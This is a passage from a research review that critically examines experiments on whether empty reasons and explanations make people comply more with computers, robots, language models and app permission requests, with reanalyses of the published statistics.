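If t was 14.60, the standard deviation within each group was about 1.1. People in the same group would hardly have differed from one another, even though each could stop at any time. Fogg and Nass may have reported F instead of t. With two groups, F is the square of t, so t would be about 3.8 and the standard deviation about 4. The difference between the groups would still be statistically significant.

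Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I’d Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, repeated part of the experiment with 61 psychology students and did not find the effect. A computer advised the students on which items would help them survive in a desert. The helpful version gave relevant facts and told students they had scored 47 out of 50. The unhelpful version gave trivia, such as the early history of flashlights, and told them they had scored 13. The computer then asked students to rank colours by brightness so that it could learn to mimic human perception. They did about 11 rankings on average, and the computer's helpfulness made no significant difference to the number.

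This is only weak evidence against Fogg and Nass's result. The number of rankings varied so much between students (a standard deviation of 11.5) that the standard error of the difference between the two groups was about 3 rankings. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the original one, which was about five rankings. Gerritsen and colleagues also excluded seven students because they had done far more rankings than the others. If most of those seven had used the helpful computer, excluding them could have hidden the effect.

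Neither experiment included a person who asked for the same help. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues that compared human and robot partners in simple games about cooperation and sharing. People preferred to cooperate with a human, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much people reciprocated with humans and robots. So people may return favours to machines, but this experiment gives no sign that they do so more readily than with other people.

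### The copier design with a computer

Liang, Lee and Jang (2013), in *Mindlessness and gaining compliance in Computer-Human Interaction*, came closest to repeating the copier experiment with a computer. They varied the reason given for a request (none, a placebic justification or a sufficient reason) and the size of the request (small, medium or large), for a total of nine combinations.

They wanted to know whether people follow social rules with computers because they don't bother to think (the motivational reading of mindlessness) or because they lack the attention to do so (the cognitive reading). In their view, Langer's original theory is motivational, but researchers who study computers have often assumed the cognitive reading. Those researchers have also tended to measure what people think of a computer rather than what they do for it.

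The size of the request helps to distinguish the two explanations, because only the motivational one predicts that an empty reason will stop working as the favour grows. According to the paper's abstract, the data are consistent with the motivational explanation. The abstract gives no compliance rates, so it does not show how many more people an empty reason persuaded. The experimenters also did not vary how busy people were, so a large request may simply have caught the attention of distracted people.

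Liang and colleagues also found that compliance was not correlated with feeling obliged to the computer, liking it or being in a good mood, a result they contrast with Fogg and Nass's findings. If people help a computer in order to repay it, those who feel more obliged should help more. Someone who grants a trivial request without thinking needs no particular feeling about whoever made it, so the lack of a correlation fits the motivational explanation.

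People may feel obliged to a machine without noticing or admitting it. Gerritsen and colleagues write that the participants in Fogg's research did not explicitly report feeling beholden to the helpful computer, even though they did more favours for it. To rule out obligation, an experimenter would have to vary it directly, for example by having the computer help only some participants before it makes its request.

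The main limitation for the claim about computers is that the experiment varied the reason and the size of the request, but not who made it. It can show whether an empty reason makes people more likely to comply with a computer's request, but not whether this effect is larger than it would be for a person's request. The copier experiment's figures for a person aren't a suitable comparison, because that experiment used different favours and participants in a different decade.

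### Text messages that begin with "because"

In the text-message trial by Heino and colleagues, giving reasons made no detectable difference to how long students wore a motion sensor. A modem sent the messages each morning. Those with a reason had the word "because" straight after the greeting so that students would see it in the preview on their phones. One version began "Because the study wouldn't succeed without your help". Over the week, the mean wearing time was about 70 minutes longer with reasons, but the median was shorter.

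It's unlikely that the reasons failed only because students didn't read them. About 75% of those who answered a questionnaire said they had read the message on at least four mornings, and students who read more messages did not wear the sensor for longer. More importantly, the reminders may not have worked at all. Students who had declined to receive any messages wore the sensor for about as long as those who got them. This comparison is not a fair test of reminders, because students chose whether to receive them, but if a message has no effect on behaviour, changing its wording is unlikely to help.

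Heino and colleagues suggest that reasons may increase compliance only when people talk face to face. This would weaken the claim about computers, but their experiment didn't test it, since nobody received the same reasons in person. It is also unclear whether the students thought the messages came from a machine. A research assistant had offered them the reminders, so they may well have thought the researchers were asking.

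### Chatbots and robots that use persuasion techniques

Salespeople sometimes ask for a small favour first, because someone who has granted it is more likely to agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, had people ask a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot then asked them to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Some people first had to rate the conversation from one to five stars. With some people, the chatbot behaved more like a person by calling itself Alex, making small talk and responding to how they said they were feeling. The table shows how many of the 153 people in the analysis agreed to the questionnaire.

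| Chatbot | Asked directly | Asked for a star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

Asking for the star rating first seems to have helped, but this may be because the researchers excluded 22 people who refused to give one. People whom the chatbot asked directly couldn't be excluded this way, since they weren't asked for a rating first. If the groups were about the same size and all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, agreement after the rating request would fall from about 86% to about two-thirds, below the roughly 73% among people asked directly. This is the worst case, but it means that the experiment can't establish that the technique worked.

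The benefit of human-like behaviour doesn't depend on that exclusion. But the human-like chatbot said its request was meant to improve itself, while the plain one said it was meant to improve the interaction in general. Some of the 21-point gain among people asked directly could have come from this difference in the stated reason. The chat ended whatever people answered, so the experiment measured how many agreed to help, not how many would have spent the time.

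Adam and colleagues did not compare the chatbot with a human agent, and they explicitly avoid concluding that chatbots are more or less persuasive than people. But making the chatbot seem less like a machine increased compliance, which should not have happened if people complied because they defer to machines. Evidence on whether human-likeness increases compliance with robots is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier research, including an experiment by Agrawal and Williams in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like. Several other studies in the review found that human-likeness had no significant effect.

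Büttner and colleagues tested the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, in which someone makes an extreme request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. A humanoid robot spoke to 102 passers-by in a German shopping street. It asked 53 of them to help international students for two hours a week for two years and, if they refused, to help just once. It asked the other 49 only to help once. Starting with the extreme request did not increase agreement. About 42% of the first group agreed to one of the two requests, compared with 51% of the second group.

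A quarter of people agreed to the two years, which is the more surprising result. In four earlier experiments in which a person made the requests, no more than 8% agreed to the extreme one, and between 17% and 33% agreed to the smaller one when it was the only request. People may have been more willing to say yes to the robot than to a person, but the earlier experiments asked for help at a juvenile detention centre, which may have appealed to fewer people. The passers-by had also chosen to stop and talk to a robot, and it told them to say yes if they could imagine helping "in principle". Some may have been enjoying the conversation with no intention of turning up.

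### Faulty robots and a staged fire

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. The robot made several unusual requests. According to Büttner and colleagues, it asked people to water a plant with orange juice. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to substantially affect whether they did what it asked. If people complied because they trusted the robot, they should have complied less when it was faulty.

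The kind of task did matter, for instance whether people could undo its effects. The formula for when to check roughly predicts this, since a mistake that nobody can reverse is usually worse. The result also suggests that people were not simply obeying. But participants in a laboratory may assume that the researchers have planned everything and will take responsibility for the plant. They might also have poured the orange juice just as readily if a person had asked, which the experiment did not test.

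Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a much more serious situation. A robot first guided each participant to a room, and did so badly for half of them. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly. This is strong evidence that most people would follow the robot in that situation. If fewer than 89% of people would do so, the chance of all 26 participants following it would be less than 1 in 20.

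The researchers had not expected this. World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) reports that they suggested the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. Time pressure could explain this difference, but so could other differences between a simulation and a real building full of smoke.

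The experiment had no human guide for comparison. People in a smoke-filled building have little time to judge who is leading them, and they might also have followed a person who had got lost a few minutes earlier. Everyone followed the robot, so a human guide could not have done better. The experiment shows that an emergency can override people's doubts about a machine, but it does not show that they would have doubted a person more.

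### When a person gives the same order

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, compared a robot with a person. An experimenter told people to rename hundreds of computer files by hand, changing each extension from "jpg" to "png", and pressed them to continue when they wanted to stop. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, both called Jim (Discover, *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords*, 2014). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of people obeyed the man and 46% obeyed the robot.

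In Young and Cormier's (2014) experiment, a man was much better than a robot at getting people to continue with dull work, which is the reverse of what the claim about computers assumes. But the man and the robot differed in other ways too. The man wore a lab coat, while the robot was shorter than a toddler and had an unthreatening voice. Some people also thought the robot was malfunctioning when it told them to do something so odd, and some treated a person as the real authority behind it. If people obeyed the robot because they believed the researchers wanted them to, then even the 46% who obeyed it overstates the robot's own authority. *Can robots be managers, too?* suggests that robots may eventually take over some of managers' simpler tasks, and the experiment supports the idea that a robot can press people to keep working.

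Later experiments suggest that the robot's small size was not the whole explanation. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people searched for targets on a screen, and when they asked to stop, a coach repeatedly urged them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, either in the room or on live video. A second study added another type of robot and recruited people who were used to a strict chain of command. In both studies people complied with a robot for up to 11 minutes, but less than they did with a person. How human the robot looked and whether it was physically present had only weak effects.

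Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues likewise found in *Please continue, we need more data* (2016) that about half of people would continue a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's form nor whether people thought it was acting on its own made a detectable difference. The researchers suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. In one study in the 2025 review, people worked with both a robot and another person, and were influenced more by whichever had authority. But in another study, Saunderson and Nejat found that people were more likely to comply with a robot that did not act as an authority. People may accept a robot's authority when someone has clearly given it that role, but resist when it merely behaves as if it were in charge.

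*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024) reports experiments in which people adhered less to recommendations to behave ethically when these came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one. The researchers attribute this to people worrying less about how an AI would judge them. People could also be less likely to do small favours for a computer, since few are embarrassed to refuse one.

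When fewer people comply with a machine than with a person, a reason has more room to increase compliance with the machine. If 46% of people obey a robot and 86% obey a man, an empty reason could add 20 percentage points for the robot but at most 14 for the man. That result would be evidence that empty reasons help machines more, but not that over-trust is the cause.

These experiments also used orders that people had good reason to resist, so none shows what happens when the favour is so small that hardly anyone minds granting it, which is where empty reasons have worked best. Some recent studies vary features of the machine rather than the type of source. For example, *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) varied the height of a robotic object that asked people to volunteer for a tedious task, to see whether a taller robot is more persuasive, as taller people seem to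 be.

### Language models compared with people

A language model can produce fluent arguments, so people may respond to it differently than to a small robot reciting a script. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares language models with people who were paid to persuade quiz takers to choose particular answers. On one measure, limited to questions about future events, quiz takers complied with the language model 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 58.7%. Complying meant accepting an answer, so the result is about advice rather than favours.

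The study also doesn't show that people deferred to the model because it was a machine. In the first experiment, 161 of the 318 quiz takers with a human persuader thought they were talking to an AI, so the researchers could compare people who had the same kind of persuader but different beliefs about it. They tentatively concluded that differences in communication style, more than these beliefs, may explain why the order of the questions mattered differently for human and AI persuaders. If communication style also explains the model's advantage in compliance, a person who sent the same messages would have done just as well.

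People's beliefs about the source may matter more for some questions than for others. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a study in which people conformed more to an AI than to a person when counting things, but more to a person when deciding what an image meant. Whether to do someone a favour is a matter of judgement with no correct answer, so people who would trust a computer to count for them may not be particularly inclined to do what it asks.

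## Experiments with empty explanations of a computer's recommendation

Software often gives a reason for its recommendations, such as "because you watched" a similar film. Researchers study whether these explanations help people decide when to trust the software, and a few have compared them with placebic explanations, which give no real reason. In these experiments the empty explanation comes from a machine, but it supports advice, not a request for a favour. The researchers have also often measured how much people say they trust the software rather than what they do.

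### A meal plan for a mother who dislikes salad

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the copier experiment to a smartphone app. They chose a low-risk, everyday task to match the small favours in that experiment. Their 30 participants, all Germans with a background in IT, had to put together a diet for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose four to six kilograms in three months. Salad was her least favourite food, and she wanted to eat something else as long as this didn't affect the result too much.

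Participants entered the mother's details into a mock-up of a nutrition app, which then showed a recommended meal and two alternatives for each of breakfast, lunch and dinner. The recommended lunch was a salad. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic (empty) ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, such as "the algorithm calculates the need for calories and nutritional values". The real explanations also included the system's level of certainty about a recommendation.

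The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed with three statements afterwards, and how many chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Believed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

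Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results because the groups were small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.005 for the difference in trust between the first two groups (the top row). This is fairly good evidence that the placebic texts raised stated trust, even allowing for the questionnaire having several questions to pick from. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the salad, so the difference in what people chose could be due to chance. If nobody in a group of ten chooses the salad, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, and if four do, it could be as low as 12%.

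All ten participants who received no explanation from the system said they had avoided the salad because the mother disliked it. The four in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her, while the four who chose it in the real group cited the system's high certainty. Three others in the placebic group said the information was not enough to overrule the mother's taste. Participants therefore seem to have read the texts and thought about them, so mindlessness is unlikely to explain why some chose the salad.

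### A promise backed by the algorithm's authority

One of the placebic texts was not empty. It said that participants would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The promised result mattered because the mother was willing to give up her preference if it would slow her progress too much. People without explanations could see that the app recommended the salad, but they were not told that it would work better than the alternatives. Someone who read the promise carefully and believed it had a good reason to choose the salad.

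The second part is meant as the reason, but it doesn't support the promise. The same sentence says that the algorithm had also calculated the two alternatives, so being calculated by an algorithm can't be why the salad was better. The reason would convince only someone who already thinks that an algorithm's first choice must be good.

"The algorithm calculated it" is a placebic justification when a recommendation plainly comes from an algorithm, because it adds no information. A person prone to automation bias may still take it as a strong argument, though few people would be as impressed by a friend who recommended a salad "since I thought of it". If deference to machines ever strengthens an empty reason, it should do so when the reason is only a reminder that a machine is involved.

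The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the placebic group got the promise, the word "since" and the appeal to the algorithm all at once. The promise alone might account for all four salads. An experimenter could give one group only the promise and another the promise with the reason, then repeat both conditions with advice from a dietitian ("since the dietitian chose it") to see whether the reason adds more when the advice comes from an algorithm. A clearly wrong recommendation would also make a better test, because the salad may have been the best choice for losing weight, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a commission error.

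Some of the app's other placebic texts were closer to the copier experiment, since they accompanied requests. One asked people to enter the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". But entering these details was part of the task, and the experiment did not measure whether the reason made anyone more willing to enter them.

### Empty reasons without the promise

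In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a purer placebic explanation. Thirty-seven students aged 13 to 18 solved exercises on Wiski, a mathematics website. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more, and students could do one of these or choose their own from the full list. Twelve students saw a real explanation, which estimated how many attempts they would need and showed how many their peers had needed. Another 12 read only that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 saw no explanation.

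The placebic explanation did not significantly raise stated trust compared with no explanation. In this sample, students who saw it gave the site the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. The real explanation scored higher than both on a combined measure of trust, so its content mattered. Some students noticed that the placebic reason was empty, and one complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". Another was satisfied, writing that "the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm".

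Behaviour changed more than the ratings did. Students given no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those given the placebic one (p = 0.039). This is the most direct evidence that an empty reason can make people more likely to follow a machine, but it is weak. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The published statistics also imply that the comparison included only 20 of the 25 students in the two groups. The stakes were very low, since accepting a bad recommendation led at worst to an unsuitable maths exercise.

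Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment on learning in *Beyond Satisfaction*. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the American state pension, and then took a test without help. After each practice problem, everyone saw the correct answer. One group also saw a useful explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another group saw a placebic one, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual".

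In the test, people who had seen placebic explanations were wrong by an average of 3.05 years, compared with 2.87 for people who had seen none and 2.52 for people who had seen useful ones. Yet the placebic group was about as satisfied with the AI agent as the group that got useful explanations. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps. Their results don't show that empty explanations please people, because they didn't ask the group without explanations about the agent. They did ask all three groups about the practice session, and placebic explanations made no significant difference to the answers.

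The agent gave its answer only after people had committed to their own, so the experiment did not measure compliance. Shymanski and colleagues do describe a 2024 study by Pias and colleagues in which placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier, compared with no explanation.

### False reasons and irrelevant ones

Researchers also cite some experiments that used false or irrelevant explanations rather than empty ones. A false reason adds misleading information, so people may respond to it differently than to an empty one.

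In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions, half of which were wrong, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw a "bogus" explanation with each prediction. To produce each explanation, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

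Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. Chance could easily produce this difference, and on average both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Before anyone had seen the AI's predictions, the group that would get explanations had guessed 70% of the songs correctly and the other group 63%, so the first group had less reason to change its answers. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation does not always persuade people, at least when they have already committed to an answer.

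In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that a bad explanation can be worse than none. They showed 60 students 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. For some students, the system highlighted the features it had supposedly used, such as the eyes and ears. For others, it highlighted irrelevant areas, such as trees in the background. Students who saw the irrelevant highlights underestimated the system's accuracy, although it made as many mistakes for them as for the other groups.

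A student could learn something from these highlights, although the researchers call them meaningless. A system that identifies a dog by the trees behind it may well fail on the next picture, so it was sensible to expect more mistakes. People may object to a plainly bad reason even if they would accept an empty one. The result resembles Folkes's finding that selfish reasons reduced compliance at the copier.

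In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen et al., 2024), misleading explanations increased compliance. The 162 participants predicted whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw a system's prediction, which was actually random, and could keep or change their own. Some also saw an explanation, for example that 86.36% of people with similar values were at low risk. Such figures came from real data but played no part in the system's prediction.

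When the system disagreed with them, people who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). With explanations, the estimated chance of switching rose from about 71% to 87% among people with no confidence in their first answer, and from about 10% to 14% among confident people. Those who saw explanations also said they trusted the system more.

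Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that studies of explanations disagree partly because some tasks are easier to judge than others. Nourani's students could tell a cat from a dog, so they did not need the explanation to know whether the system was right. Few people can tell from a table of chemical measurements whether water is safe, so they look for other signs that the system is competent. This fits most of the results. Old Eurovision songs are also hard to judge, but people had intuitions about them that were right more often than the AI.

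### Explanations of wrong answers

Designers often hope that explanations will reveal a machine's mistakes. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with 218 people who rated six job applicants. A system had scored each applicant's suitability, and three of the scores were 40 percentage points too low. Half of the participants also saw bar charts showing what had raised or lowered each score. For the wrong scores, the charts contained errors that participants could catch by checking the CV, such as a strongly negative bar for an above-average final grade.

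The charts had the opposite of their intended effect. When the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to them than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. When the scores were right, the charts made little difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the system better. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that merely having an explanation may persuade people, whatever it contains. But the content of the charts could also have persuaded them, because it agreed with the wrong scores. Someone who took a negative bar for English skills at face value had a new reason to mark the applicant down. Measuring how much of the effect came from merely having an explanation would require a group with empty charts.

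*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations from language models can also make people rely more on wrong answers. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that wrong answers had less influence when their explanations contained inconsistencies. This suggests that people respond to more than the form of an explanation. However, inconsistencies can only reduce reliance if people notice them, and many explanations of wrong answers are consistent.

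Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that people could not check at all. They showed school leavers questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. They accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw only the answer, and 66% when they also saw an argument for it.

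The researchers describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative, though their own figures suggest the explanations were somewhat informative. The argument raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and the published accuracy rates imply that it raised acceptance of wrong ones only from about 53% to 58%. With 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw no explanation. Participants may have picked up some real clues from the arguments even though they couldn't solve the problems.

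None of these three experiments included a placebic explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did, but it used language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written explanation. An explanation taken from a different forecast raised the models' confidence about as much as the right one did, but did not make them more accurate. The rise in confidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and a language model's reaction to extra text is weak evidence of how a person would react.

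A citation can also appear to support an answer without doing so. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research in which citations increased trust in a language model's answers even when the citations supported those answers only weakly. A reader who sees a reference but doesn't open it is in much the same position as someone who hears "because" and doesn't consider the reason that follows.

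### Saying one trusts a machine and doing what it recommends

The table compares the effects of explanations on stated trust and on behaviour, each measured against people who saw no explanation.

| Study | Explanation | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Placebic, with a promise | Higher | More chose the salad, possibly by chance |
| Ooge and colleagues | Placebic | No clear difference | Accepted more recommendations |
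| Spillner and colleagues | Bogus | Slightly higher | No clear difference |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Misleading | Higher | Switched to the system's answer more often |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Charts that matched the scores | No clear difference | Stayed closer to wrong scores |

The explanations' effects on stated trust did not match their effects on behaviour. Spillner's participants with bogus explanations said they trusted the AI slightly more but did not follow it more, although only 31 of the 80 answered the trust questionnaire. In Hunsicker's experiment, stated trust was almost unrelated to whether people saw explanations (a correlation of −0.04), but their ratings of applicants still changed, a harm that measuring trust alone would have missed.

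In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more. But the correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. People who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less. One participant who looked at the evidence wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

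One reason for the gap is that people risk nothing by saying they trust an app, while following it may mean giving up a good guess or serving someone a lunch they dislike. People may also rate an app highly because they think the designers were considerate to explain it. The claim about empty reasons concerns compliance, so behaviour is better evidence than ratings, but there is much less of it. Among the experiments with placebic explanations, Eiband's had the confounding promise and Ooge's had very few students, which leaves the study by Pias and colleagues as the main support.

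### The same empty reason from a person

Two studies summarised by Shymanski and colleagues compared placebic (empty) explanations from people and machines, and both found the opposite of what the claim about computers predicts. In a 2021 study by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations reduced people's uncertainty and increased their trust when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. A 2022 study by Lee, Kim and colleagues examined moderators who remove online comments, and found that placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

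These results count against the claim more directly than anything else in this research, because both studies varied the source as well as the reason. However, they measured what people thought of a decision, not whether they complied with a request. People may also want different things from a person's explanation than from a computer's. A person who gives any reason shows some respect for the listener, which may make a decision seem fairer, while an automatic message doesn't show that respect.

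Saying that "the algorithm" chose something might still make people more likely to follow a computer's recommendation, even though a generic empty reason does not, because many people expect AI to work well. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters that flashed on a screen while they believed, falsely, that an AI was adjusting the pace. Participants expected to do better with the AI, even when the researchers had told them that it made people perform worse and feel more stressed. If believing that an AI is present raises expectations this much, reminding people that "the algorithm" chose something could raise them further. But the reminder may have no added effect on people who already know that they are using an AI.

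### What a placebic control group adds

Most studies of explanations compare a system that explains itself with one that doesn't, so they can't show whether the content of the explanation helped. Suppose 50% of people follow a system's advice with no explanation, 62% with a placebic one and 65% with a real one. Without the placebic group, researchers would credit the real explanation with a gain of 15 points, although 12 of them came from having any explanation at all. Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebic group for this reason, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, advises researchers who compare explanations to include a baseline such as random ones.

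Kloft and colleagues distinguish placebo studies, which compare a placebo with a control condition, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a working treatment with a placebo. Designers need a placebo-controlled study to find out whether an explanation is informative. The claim about empty reasons concerns the effect of the placebo by itself, so testing it requires a placebo study. An experiment with control, placebo and treatment groups can answer both questions.

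The placebic explanation should be about as long as the real one, so that people aren't just responding to the amount of text, and it should contain no promise about the result. Researchers also have to decide whether it may mention the algorithm. "We recommend this exercise because it is the recommended one" tests only the effect of phrasing something as a reason, while "because the algorithm calculated it" also tests the effect of the machine's authority. Shymanski and colleagues point out that restatements, tautologies and off-topic remarks may all have different effects, and no experiment described here compared them.

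Eiband and colleagues suggest that an app could show new users placebic explanations until it has enough data for real ones. They also warn that companies could use placebic explanations to deceive people, and quote the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that a company might "provide an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". Ooge and colleagues advise against using empty explanations as placeholders, because low ratings from the students in their study suggest that such explanations could make a site seem less honest.

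## Permission requests from apps and approval prompts from AI agents

Smartphone users regularly decide whether to comply with requests from software. An app must request permission before it can use a phone's location, camera or contacts, and the user can allow or deny it. The app may also show a permission rationale, a text explaining the request. On iPhones this text appears in the system's dialog, while Android developers can put it on a separate screen. Like the copier experiment, but on a very large scale, permission dialogs combine a request, sometimes a reason, and a yes-or-no answer that researchers can count.

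But refusing an app's request can make the app much less useful, as when a map app can't find the phone, so people may agree whatever reason they are given. The consequences of agreeing are also harder to judge than a short wait at a copier, since they depend on what the developer later does with the data.

### Requests with and without a reason

Tan and colleagues (2014) showed people screenshots of iPhone permission requests, one with text stating the purpose of the request and one without. According to a summary by Xu in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, the 568 participants approved 74% of the requests with the text and 66% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

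To test whether the content of an explanation mattered, the researchers invented an app called Party Planner and gave its permission request one of 14 explanations. People rated some explanations more highly than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between them. Later papers cite this as evidence that an explanation raises approval whatever it contains.

*Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment with 772 participants, about 55 for each text, which is too few to rule out large differences between the texts. If around 70% of people approved, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The approval rate could therefore have been 15 points higher for one text than for another without the difference being statistically significant.

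Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, found a larger effect of giving a reason. They had 473 people use clickable copies of Android apps. Each person got four permission requests, with or without a reason, either when the app opened or when they reached the feature that needed the permission. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of agreeing by 2.73. People agreed to 74% of requests made when the app opened without a reason, and the odds ratio implies that a reason would have raised this to about 89%.

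Every rationale in this experiment named a real function, such as finding nearby bus stops, so the effect could have come from the content of the rationale or just from its form as a reason. When the researchers asked what the text had said, 49% of the answers were correct and 45% were unrelated to it. Rationales still increased agreement among people who recalled at least one. The researchers did not report the same analysis for people who recalled none, which would better test whether the form alone is enough.

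### Android users on their own phones

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded real permission decisions rather than answers to questions about screenshots and mock-up apps, which don't require people to give up any data. For 30 days, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions ran the researchers' monitoring app on their own phones. They made 36,152 decisions, about 21 each, and denied 16.7% of the requests.

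Users in the study denied 7.1% of permission requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for 11 other factors, including country, the type of permission and whether the user had expected the request. But developers chose whether to explain their requests, and only 15% of the apps gave explanations. The developers who gave explanations may also have made apps that people trusted more, or asked at better moments.

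A more serious problem is that the researchers left out some refusals. An explanation on Android often appears on its own screen, with a button such as "Not now". Someone who presses it may never see the system's dialog, and the 7.1% covers only answers to that dialog. Cao and colleagues identified 540 refusals on explanation screens but excluded them because only 15% of apps were affected. Those are the apps that gave explanations, however, so excluding the refusals distorts the comparison.

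A rough correction reverses the result. The researchers collected 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in the system's dialog. If people denied 7.1% of those requests, that makes about 128 denials. Adding the 540 earlier refusals gives

(128 + 540) / (1,804 + 540) = 28%

The corrected figure is nearly twice the 15.4% for requests without an explanation. It is too high if some people pressed "Not now" several times or agreed later. It could also be too low, since the researchers checked only the English messages for early refusals. Either way, the published figures don't establish that explanations halve refusals. Many people refused at the separate explanation screen, which gives them an extra chance to say no.

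### A specific reason or a vague one

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel tested the wording of the reasons apps give for permission requests in *The Power of Words* (2025). They combined phrases from real apps into 320 texts and showed four to each of 960 people, one for each of the camera, location, microphone and storage permissions. Half of the texts named a specific function, such as scanning documents, and the other half said only that the app needed the permission "to work correctly".

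The researchers compared each change in wording with a generic text, such as "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." The table shows the effects, with percentages calculated from the published odds ratios. People rated how informed they felt on a seven-point scale.

| Wording | Odds ratio for allowing | Share allowing | Change in feeling informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | – | 64% | – |
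| Names a specific function | 1.12 (not significant) | 66% | +0.16 |
| Promises not to collect or transfer data | 1.43 | 72% | +0.24 |
| Adds that the user can change the setting later | 1.28 | 69% | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Refers to a privacy policy | 1.07 (not significant) | 65% | +0.11 |
| Says "We would like" access | 0.71 | 56% | +0.06 (not significant) |

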